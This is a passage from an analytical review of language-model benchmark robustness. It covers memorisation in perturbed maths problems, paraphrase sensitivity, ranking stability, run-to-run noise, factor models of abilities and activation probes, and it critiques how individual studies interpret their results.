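| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |

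Długosz and colleagues correctly say that the control accounts for the significance of half of these cases, but it only partly explains the drops themselves. On the regression's logarithmic scale, number load explains about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini and 40% for Mistral, but only about a fifth for Gemma-7b-it and Gemma-2b. The drops for the two Gemma models stopped being significant mainly because they were already close to the threshold.

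In another experiment, Długosz and colleagues asked the models to write a short Python function for each problem and had a computer run it, so the models didn't have to do the arithmetic. Phi-2 then scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, and its 20-point drop disappeared. This is good evidence that Phi-2 could work out what to calculate in the variants about as often as in the originals. It also suggests that number load is a crude measure, because it explained only about a fifth of Phi-2's drop. Number load ignores fractions, decimals, carrying and the size of intermediate results. Writing code may also have helped by getting Phi-2 to answer more questions, since it left a considerable number unanswered with the standard prompt.

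For other models, memorised patterns are a plausible explanation. The standard prompt contains eight solved examples that researchers have used with GSM8K for years. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the solutions, Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 87.0% to 73.0% on the originals but only from 79.4% to 72.8% on the variants, which left almost no gap between the two. The familiar problems and the familiar prompt may together have triggered solutions learned in training. Długosz and colleagues suspect something similar in Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, which showed a drop only with the standard prompt, where large numbers had little or no effect. They acknowledge that they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting. Llama-3-8B, for example, fell from 55% to 21% on the originals after the rewording and often returned an empty answer, which has little to do with memory or arithmetic.

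All 20 models are open, have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and come from the generation that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested in 2024. Długosz and colleagues left out GPT-4o, o1-preview and all newer models. Their results weaken an argument about the models of that time but don't show how current models handle large numbers.

### Well-known and little-known problems

More capable models rarely fail at school arithmetic, so testing whether they rely on familiar problems requires harder ones. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four sets of mathematics problems. Two come from AIME, an American competition for school students. A third, Beyond-AIME, is at least as hard, but far fewer people use it.

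Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite each problem as a text template, a program that draws new values, and a program that computes the answer. They accepted the result only if it reproduced the original problem's known answer. The variants require the same computation but have new numbers, names and wording, and are sometimes in another language. Six experts solved all 220 AIME and Beyond-AIME items without seeing the code and accepted every one, so wrong labels are an unlikely explanation for any drop in scores.

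| Problem set | Hard for these models | Widely circulated | Originals | Variants | Change in points | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | No | Yes | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | Yes | No | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | Yes | Yes, for less time | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | Yes | Yes | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 | 16 of 16 |

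Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 14 points when the problems were rewritten, while accuracy on Beyond-AIME hardly changed. If rewriting made hard problems harder in general, accuracy on Beyond-AIME should have fallen too. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the specific AIME problems. The smaller drop on AIME 2025 fits this explanation, since those problems had been public for less time. The pattern also held when other models wrote the variants. Accuracy fell by 12.8 points on AIME 2024 and 6.9 on AIME 2025 with variants by Gemini 3 Pro, and by 15.1 and 6.3 points with variants by Claude Opus 4.6.

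The drop on the altered AIME problems is much better evidence of memorisation than the drop on GSM-Symbolic, but it has a similar statistical weakness. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so a 14-point drop is about four problems. Cheng and colleagues calculate their margins of error from the differences among models, which are a poor guide to how the result would change with 30 other problems. If a few templates happened to produce harder variants, all 16 models would do worse together.

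One of their own examples seems to be a case of this. The original asks about random colourings of the corners of an octagon, and the variant asks the same about a polygon with 12 corners, which raises the number of possible colourings from 256 to 4,096. Solving the original requires checking cases with up to four corners of one colour, and solving the variant requires checking up to six. Gemini 3 Pro handled the cases up to four and made a mistake at five. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as the model reusing the structure of a known solution, but the variant is also more work for someone who has never seen the original.

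Their other example is more persuasive. DeepSeek V3.2 solved a problem about placing chips on a 5 × 5 grid but failed on a 1 × 2 grid because it treated the smaller grid as a 2 × 2 square. A smaller grid should make the problem easier, and the model's error kept the square shape of the original grid.

To rule out added difficulty, Cheng and colleagues checked how much the variants of the two AIME years differ from the originals in their text and numbers, and found similar amounts of change. They acknowledge that this measures the size of a change, not its effect on difficulty. They propose a more decisive test that compares problems published before the models' training ended with problems published afterwards. If familiarity causes the drop in scores, only the older set should show one.

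The flat result for GSM8K also needs some caution. In a separate test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed 2.1% of the original problems but only 0.8% of the variants, which suggests that rewriting removed some faulty questions. The resulting rise in scores could hide a small drop caused by the variants being less familiar.

The same design would suit HellaSwag-Pro. Researchers could write new everyday scenes that no model has seen, check that models score about as well on them as on the old ones, and apply the seven rules to both. If accuracy fell equally on both sets, familiarity with HellaSwag could not be the main reason for the drop, and researchers would need to examine the rules themselves.

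### Keeping the method or changing it

Cheng and colleagues try to keep the computation the same. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also includes variants in which the original method no longer works. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each of 279 problems, taken from the hardest in MATH, a collection based on American school competitions. The simple variant can be solved in the same way as the original. The hard variant looks almost as similar to the original as the simple one does, but requires a different and more difficult solution.

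| Model | Originals | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The simple variants can be used to test for memorisation because MATH has a training part, which developers may use freely, and a test part, which they are supposed to leave out of training. Averaged over the 18 models, accuracy was 4.2 points lower on the simple variants than on the originals for problems from the training part, but only 0.1 points lower for problems from the test part. If the students had unknowingly made the variants slightly harder, accuracy should have dropped on both parts.

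The clearest case is MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics. It solved 32% of the original problems from the training part but only 7% of their simple variants. On the test part, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the variants. Most of its success on the training problems depended on their exact form.

All 18 models did worse on the hard variants, but Huang and colleagues made these problems harder on purpose, so a drop was expected even without memorisation. To find out whether memorisation contributed, they read the models' solutions. In one original problem, three of ten people seated around a table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they are in three adjacent seats (1/12). In the hard variant, the three are chosen in order, and the first must be next to the second and the second next to the third, so the second must be in the middle (1/36).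 Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated this as the original condition and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude's (25%) to memorisation of this kind. These counts are too small for the difference between the models to mean much. The other errors were ordinary failures such as miscalculations and missing cases. Much of the drop on the hard variants therefore seems to come from real difficulty, with misapplied methods adding to it.

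An experiment with worked examples supports the idea that a known solution can mislead a model. When Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, many models solved some hard variants they had previously failed but failed others they had previously solved. For most models, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the models' answers vary between attempts. Claude, for example, solved the seating variant in only 10 of 20 tries. A comparison with an unrelated worked example would show how much of the harm came from the original solution.

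### Variants made difficult on purpose

In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite mathematics questions with the aim of making them harder. They first gave 2,000 questions to 35 language models and used the Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They then trained a program to predict which of two questions is harder, and rewarded the rewriting model for producing questions that this program rated as harder than the originals. The rewriting model also received a reward for correctness, as judged by GPT-5-mini.

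Li, Xu and colleagues applied the rewriting model to 40 problems from AMC and 30 from AIME, both American competitions. Across 26 models, accuracy fell by an average of 21.73% of its original value, equivalent to a fall from 80% to about 63%. They take this as a sign of "limited robustness in mathematical reasoning".

Greater question difficulty is a simpler explanation for the drop in scores. In the Rasch model, which Li, Xu and colleagues use, a harder question lowers everyone's chance of success. If the difficulty d rises by 0.87, a test taker who used to score 80% will score 63% with the same ability θ. Li, Xu and colleagues trained the rewriting model to raise difficulty, so the drop shows that the training worked. It would have occurred even if the test takers were perfectly consistent.

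They point out that they mean difficulty for models, which need not be difficulty for people. The drop would still be a form of fragility if the rewritten problems were hard only because of their phrasing and people found them as easy as the originals. But the rewriting model was allowed to add constraints, which may make a problem more work for anyone.

Cheng and colleagues also produced harder problems deliberately, but they describe the lower scores as room for measuring further progress. When they modified problems from AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 68.7%. But accuracy rose from 31.8% to 44.6% when they modified problems from AMO-Bench, whose makers had selected them because strong models struggled with them. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to regression toward the mean, because problems that are unusually hard for models tend to become closer to average in difficulty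 when changed. The reverse should apply to unusually easy problems, so a benchmark that starts from questions models answer well may show a drop in accuracy after almost any substantial change.

The Rasch model can still help to find fragile models if researchers compare each model's drop in score with the drop expected from its ability. If d rises by 0.87, a model that scored 90% on the originals should score about 79% on the harder versions. If it scored 60% instead, something affected it more than the other models. This comparison can't detect a weakness that all the models share, such as overlooking a "not", because the shared failures would raise the estimate of difficulty. Detecting a shared weakness requires an estimate of difficulty from outside the models, for example from a large enough group of people answering the same questions.

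## Experiments that reword questions without changing their meaning

A good rewording tests the same fact through the same kind of task. If a model correctly predicts what a woman does next when she "grabs the pole" but not when she "grasps the metal rod", a missing skill is unlikely to be the reason for the error. Either the model uses its knowledge inconsistently, or the right answer was a lucky guess, or the rewording changed the meaning or made the question harder.

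### PertEval and the problem of sameness

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to alter questions without changing the knowledge they test. In *PertEval*, they changed questions from four MMLU subjects in six ways. One was to have a language model paraphrase the text sentence by sentence. The other five changed only the format, for example by reversing the options, placing them before the question, or asking separately whether each one is correct.

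Human raters then scored a sample of ten questions per subject on whether the wording was clear and the information, reasoning and answer had stayed the same. A score of 5 meant a perfect match, and 4 was the borderline. Psychology and medicine passed, but all four groups of raters scored college mathematics between 3.6 and 3.9. Li, Hu and colleagues attribute the low scores to short questions full of symbols.

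They also gave GPT-4 Turbo altered versions of questions that all the tested models had answered correctly. If its accuracy held, they considered the change harmless. Paraphrasing passed, lowering accuracy by less than one point on average. Placing the options first lowered accuracy by 11 points in world history, but they kept that change and attributed the drop to the model's sensitivity to order. They may be right, but excusing a failure this way makes the check weak. They also assumed that a model with the relevant knowledge will answer consistently, which the experiment was supposed to test.

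With all six changes combined, they concluded that the original questions overestimated GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge by 25.8 percentage points. Paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by only 6.6 points, and lowered accuracy across the six tested models by an average of 4.1 points. Much of the 25.8-point figure therefore depends on the format changes. Requiring a separate verdict on each option, for example, makes the same extra demand as adding "none of the above". GPT-4 Turbo's main new error was selecting wrong options along with the right one, as one might expect from that format.

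### What rewording costs in accuracy

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU. They used GPT-4o mini to reword each of about 53,000 questions five times and left the answer options unchanged. On MMLU, 28 models did better on the original wording than on the rewordings, five did about the same and one did worse. With thousands of questions, even a small drop is distinguishable from the usual variation in scores, so these counts are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

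The rewordings may also contain faults. Some HellaSwag contexts deliberately stop at a fragment such as "The lady", but the instructions told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". The completed sentence could contradict the right ending. Lunardi and colleagues leave manual checks to future work. They defend the rewordings partly on the grounds that models gave more distinct answers with each one added. But adding a rewording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so faulty rewordings would produce the same trend.

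In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested changes to vocabulary and sentence structure separately. One set of variants replaced words with synonyms, and another rearranged sentences, for example from active to passive. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.7 points and rearrangement by 1.6. They conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

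One of their examples suggests another explanation. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". After the synonym step, the answer is "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", has become "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories but the synonyms are not, so a psychology student would have to translate them back before answering.

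If such cases are common, the models that know the most terms should lose the most points. Larger models did lose more on MMLU (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84), though the scores of small models that barely beat guessing also had less room to fall. On SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer in a passage, the rewriting model had to leave the answer unchanged. Synonyms lowered the score by only 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 for rearrangement. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the result is consistent with damaged terms causing part of the drop on MMLU.

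In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues compared paraphrasing with other superficial changes. The table gives the drop in percentage points caused by the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Added symbols or blank space around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrase |
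|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing barely lowered most models' scores. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. A free paraphrase can also keep a technical term that word-by-word substitution would replace, which may explain why paraphrasing lowered scores so much less than swapping in synonyms did.

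They checked meaning by asking whether a change altered the expected answer or removed necessary information, and 99.8% of the judged cases passed. This check does not cover added difficulty, so a question full of typos can pass and still be harder to read. Length and complexity do not seem to be the main reason models fail on paraphrases. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) found that paraphrases that led models into error overlapped heavily with harmless ones in word count and grammatical depth.

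Paraphrasing usually lowers scores by a few points at most, whereas some models lost more than 20 points on HellaSwag-Pro. Sensitivity to wording is therefore unlikely to explain most of that drop. Li and colleagues' finding that models do well on restatement is consistent with this.

### Why some rankings survive and others do not

Lunardi and colleagues found that rewording left rankings largely intact, while Romanou and colleagues report in *Brittlebench* that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. These findings are compatible because the two studies used different standards. Lunardi and colleagues found values above 0.9 for Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so at a tau of 0.9 about 28 would have switched, and *Brittlebench* would count that as a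 changed ranking because it counts any change.

The 34 models were also easier to rank because their average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%. The six in *Brittlebench* were much closer together, so a drop of a few points could move one below another. The type of change also matters, since quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt changed the rankings most, and Lunardi and colleagues did not test these.

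The results from Kostić and colleagues follow the same pattern. Rankings hardly changed on MMLU (tau of 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for rearrangement), where they used almost 16,000 questions and scores ranged from 13% to 86%. On AMEGA, a medical benchmark with 135 questions, tau fell to 0.89 and 0.87. Fifteen of the 23 models were within six points of each other on AMEGA's 50-point scale, so small changes in score could easily reorder them. Kostić and colleagues attribute the unstable rankings to the complexity of the task, but the small number of questions and the narrow gaps between models could produce much of the same effect.

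### Answer flips behind a stable average

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues gave 13 models several rewordings of questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Under the deterministic settings, the program always took the most probable next word rather than sampling at random.

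For each question, Faghih and colleagues compared the result on the original wording with the most common result across all wordings. GPT-4o scored 79.2% by both measures on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but the two results differed on 9.7% of the questions. The published percentages fit 144 scored questions, which gives these counts:

| | Right on most wordings | Wrong on most wordings | Total |
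|---|---|---|---|
| **Right on the original** | 107 | 7 | 114 |
| **Wrong on the original** | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| **Total** | 114 | 30 | 144 |

The seven losses and seven gains cancel out, as they did for the hypothetical Model B. The gains are also evidence that memorisation is not the only cause, because a model that had only memorised the original wording should lose correct answers when the wording changes but not gain any. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) also found flips in both directions on school science questions, but the losses outweighed the gains, and two small models lost 6 to 10 points overall.

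Among the 13 models, the mismatch reached 23% for Qwen3 0.6B on MATH-500. Mismatches on the factual benchmarks are harder to interpret because they include switches between a wrong answer and no answer. For example, Qwen3 0.6B had a 9% mismatch on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, even though it got none of the questions right.

Faghih and colleagues checked their rewordings more thoroughly than most. A language model judged whether both versions asked for the same information, and another program tested whether each version implied the other. People reviewed a sample of about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the outcome on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. Agreement was lowest on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but rose to about 98% when the researchers kept only the GSM8K rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted. They report that their conclusions held. GPT-3.5's mismatch rate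 stayed at about 13%, but GPT-4.1's fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and that of its smaller version fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. Faulty rewordings therefore seem to have caused a considerable share of the mismatches for strong models, which have few on these problems.

They also argue that a model which answers at least one wording correctly has the knowledge but cannot retrieve it reliably. This is plausible when a lucky guess is unlikely, as with an obscure name. It is less convincing if the model has narrowed the answer to two candidates. If its choice between them varied randomly with the wording, the model would be right at least once in eight wordings more than 99% of the time.

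### Flips from repeating the same prompt

Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, then in 32% of pairs of attempts at the identical prompt, one will be right and the other wrong (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Researchers who run each wording only once can mistake this variation for sensitivity to wording.

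*Brittlebench* has this limitation. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correctness into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four wordings and another in only two. The variance between the questions is 0.0625 and the average variance within them is 0.125, so two thirds of the total variance comes from differences between wordings of the same question. For most of the open models in *Brittlebench*, this share was about half. *Brittlebench* ran each prompt only once, so it treats the share as an upper limit on the effect of changing the prompts.

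Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured the noise directly, though they added irrelevant text instead of rewording. They put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of invented words such as random letter strings before each question. They sampled 20 answers with this text and 20 without it, and estimated how much change repeated runs alone would produce. These are their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in percentage points:

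| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average size of change per question | Expected from repeated runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 |

Noise accounted for almost half of GPT-5.5's apparent instability but less than a fifth of Mistral's. These estimates average over 20 answers, so single runs would be much noisier.

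Faghih and colleagues used deterministic settings, which remove random sampling but do not show whether a changed answer came from a strong preference that the new wording reversed or from a near tie that almost any change would have tipped. Zhang and colleagues found that answers tended to change more on questions where the model was uncertain, but the correlation was modest (0.21), and uncertainty did not predict whether the change would help or hurt.

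They also found that the affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between models was zero, although each model's own pattern was fairly stable when they compared two halves of its answers. Researchers could also compare models to look for faulty paraphrases. If a rewording had changed a question's meaning, many capable models should fail it, whereas flips limited to one model would suggest a problem with that model.

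Written reasoning reduces the instability but doesn't remove it. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its average change per question on MMLU-Pro, after subtracting noise, fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Romanou and colleagues found a smaller benefit for Claude Opus 4.5, where reasoning reduced the average loss from word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

### Does robustness measure more than accuracy?

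Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that consistency mostly follows from being good at a task. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question in 24 configurations, varying the wording, the number of worked examples, random symbols and the amount of randomness in the output. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

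On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 95% to 97% and robustness 81% to 94%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare robustness with a baseline in which a model with accuracy p independently has probability p of being right in each configuration. The probability that all 24 answers are right is p²⁴, or about 48% for an accuracy of 97%. Beating this baseline is not very impressive, because real questions differ in difficulty. A model that got the same 80% of questions right every time, and always gave the same wrong answer to each of the others, would be perfectly consistent, but its baseline would be below 1%.

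Other results support a link between accuracy and consistency. In the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, six models scored between 93% and 95% on the original GSM8K problems, and all had mismatch rates below 5%. Lunardi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and consistency among larger models.

Among smaller models, however, they found a correlation of −0.51. Six of their models had almost identical scores of about 24%, as one would expect if they nearly always chose the same option number. A model that did this would be consistent even if it knew none of the answers. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite a similar case from another benchmark, in which Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy on questions about financial tables (4%) and the highest robustness score (63%). That score measures how much results vary, and the results of a model that nearly always fails can't vary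 much.

The 92.4% figure also combines very easy and very hard datasets. Across such a range, accuracy can predict robustness well even if models with equal accuracy on the same dataset differ in consistency. For example, two OpenAI models with open weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were within about one point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. But the larger model gave the same answer in all configurations for 78% of the questions, and the smaller one for only 56%. With 100 questions, the 22-point gap is too large to be explained by chance. Consistency on BoolQ would therefore be much more useful than accuracy to someone choosing between these two models.

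## Correlations across benchmarks and measurements inside models

If a robustness score measures commonsense knowledge, models that do well on it should also do well on other tests of that knowledge, and the score should correlate less with tests of other things. Researchers can check this with existing scores. They can also look for the knowledge inside a model by recording its internal activity while it reads a question.

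### The abilities behind the scores

Psychologists often explain many test scores by a smaller number of abilities that they can't observe directly. The standard tool is the latent factor model, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes as:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is the list of its abilities (the factors), and e is the error, which covers whatever is peculiar to each test. L contains the loadings, which state how strongly each score depends on each ability. In an invented example, two variant types might have these loadings:

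- Restated questions = 0.8 × everyday knowledge + 0.1 × handling negation + error
- Negated questions = 0.3 × everyday knowledge + 0.8 × handling negation + error

With these loadings, the negated questions would mainly measure how well models handle negation. In practice, a program estimates the loadings from the correlations among many models' scores, and researchers name each factor by looking at the tests that load on it.

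This method is harder to apply to language models because larger models do better at almost everything, so nearly any two benchmarks correlate. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results, on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts.

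In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. The tested models' size alone predicted 47% of the variation in this factor. Earlier researchers had found such a factor too, and some had named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspects that they had largely rediscovered model size.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size as an influence on the abilities:

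f = w × log n + ε

In this formula, n is the number of parameters, w is how much each ability grows with size, and ε is the part that size doesn't explain. The scores depend on the abilities through an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate and levels off at 100%. With both changes, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Simple counting and parsing tasks loaded most on one factor, sarcasm and everyday causal judgement on another, and tasks that require tracking many steps on the third.

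Kearns takes this as a sign that the general factor was an artifact of leaving size out. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have split the general factor. Adding size improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, but made the overall fit slightly worse.

Kearns also used the abilities estimated from 18 tasks to predict scores on the remaining one. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a leading alternative that does not account for measurement error. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The sample of 4,395 models is also less informative than its size suggests, because Kearns dropped only models with missing results, not redundant ones. Other researchers who used the leaderboard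 cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

Model size may also explain correlations between robustness benchmarks and other tests. For example, ARA might correlate with another commonsense test across models of very different sizes simply because large models do better on both. Comparing models of similar size would be more informative, especially if the other test used a different format.

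### Why SAGE and HellaSwag-Pro agree

Li and colleagues compared SAGE with HellaSwag-Pro on seven open models, with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For each model, d is the difference between its ranks on the two benchmarks, and n is the number of models. The squared differences for ARA add up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 48 ÷ 336, or 0.857. ρ is 1.000 for both OA and RLA. It is 0.964 for CRA because two adjacent models, Mixtral-8x7B and Gemma-2-27B, swapped ranks.

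Li and colleagues conclude that SAGE is a reliable alternative to building such a benchmark by hand. Their data support using SAGE to rank models, although they tested only seven, so the observed correlation of 0.857 is compatible with a true value as low as about 0.3. Scores from the two benchmarks are not interchangeable, since every model's ARA was about six points lower on SAGE.

The agreement between the HellaSwag-Pro and SAGE rankings can't show that either benchmark measures knowledge, because both start from HellaSwag and apply the same seven rules. SAGE's generator and verifier also learned from the HellaSwag-Pro reviewers' decisions. If the negated questions mainly tested grammar, they would do so in both benchmarks, and the rankings could still match perfectly. Campbell and Fiske called agreement between very similar methods reliability, and required agreement between very different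 methods for validity.

The published scores of the same seven models also make it possible to check whether CRA differs from things it is not supposed to measure:

| HellaSwag-Pro's CRA compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CRA on SAGE | 0.964 |
| OA on HellaSwag-Pro | 1.000 |
| Number of parameters | 0.821 |

CRA ranks the seven models in the same order as accuracy on the unaltered questions, so it adds nothing to their ranking. Ranking them by number of parameters alone would give a similar order.

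RLA has the same problem. It is OA minus ARA, and across the seven models, ARA on HellaSwag-Pro varied by only 2.4 points while OA varied by 12.9. OA therefore almost entirely determines the RLA ranking, and the models that did best on the original questions look the most fragile. This means the perfect correlation for RLA mostly repeats the one for OA.

A larger set of models might separate these scores, but the analysis would also need to separate robustness from the effects of scoring method. In the main SAGE results, 11 open models had an ARA between 31.8% and 37.6%. GPT-4o reached 65.7%, although its OA was only 2.4 points above that of the best open model. GPT-4o may be more robust, but the gap could also arise because open and closed models were scored differently.

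### Reading a model's activations

Correlations between benchmarks only use a model's answers. Researchers who have access to an open model can also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every word or piece of a word. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from these numbers. In its most common form it calculates:

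P(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The activations are h. Training sets the weights w and the constant b but doesn't change the language model. Researchers then test the probe on new statements and report its AUC, which measures how well it separates true statements from false ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used probes to find out whether altered wording affects only a model's answers or also its internal separation of true and false statements. They tested ten open models on four datasets, including MMLU and a set of simple factual statements called True-False. They altered the statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating them, rearranging the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish.

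To measure how unfamiliar the altered text was, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Higher perplexity should mean that the text is less like the training data. Haller and colleagues confirmed this for OLMo, whose training data is public. Perplexity tended to be higher for statements whose word sequences were rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and frequency).

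They compared three ways of separating true from false statements. Two of them, a linear probe and a small neural network, take the model's activations as input. The third, P(True), gives the model six examples, asks it whether a statement is correct, and uses the probabilities of the two possible replies.

On the original True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. Separation got worse as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of this decline for the neural-network probe, and a more negative slope means a faster decline.

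| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.47 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that truthfulness representations degrade regardless of model or dataset. The results for the Llama models support this, but Gemma 3 4B barely declined on any dataset. The sizes of the slopes are also hard to interpret, because they are described as standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be lower than −1.

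The separation declined about as fast on MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly as on the full set, so a correct answer to the original question did not indicate a more stable internal representation.

### Damaged knowledge or damaged reading

Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on altered text, so the decline can't be due simply to probes trained on clean text failing to adapt. They argue that brittle knowledge, not just brittle performance, probably plays a key part in unstable benchmark scores.

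The evidence also fits another explanation. Inserting a punctuation mark every five characters breaks up familiar words, and a model that can't recognise the words can't retrieve the facts associated with them, even if those facts are still intact in its parameters. Haller and colleagues accept that some of their changes are unnatural, and explain that it is hard to automatically produce natural paraphrases that keep the meaning but are unfamiliar enough.

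The neural-network probe's performance declined much faster for Llama 3.1 70B than for the 8B version, while P(True) declined slightly less in larger models. A model computes its output from its activations, so the activations must contain any information in the output. P(True) uses a different prompt, which may help the model, but the probe may also have missed usable information. The 70B model has twice as many activations per layer, which makes it easier for a probe to learn accidental patterns from a limited set of statements.

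Studies that test a trained probe on new wording report conflicting results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models trained to give wrong answers.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that the AUC of a direction learned from original TruthfulQA questions fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on original answers still reached 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. This was a much easier test, because the rewording only added phrases such as "The answer is:" and left the answer intact.

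Negation matters most for HellaSwag-Pro because models do so badly on its negated questions. Haller and colleagues found that negation left the AUC of both activation probes unchanged but noticeably lowered that of P(True). This fits the idea that the knowledge is still present after negation but the models fail to use it properly.

A probe's accuracy on the negated set doesn't show that the models understood the "not". Every statement in the set is negated, so a model that ignored the word would still represent whether each statement was true without it. A probe trained on that set could learn to reverse the labels and score just as well.

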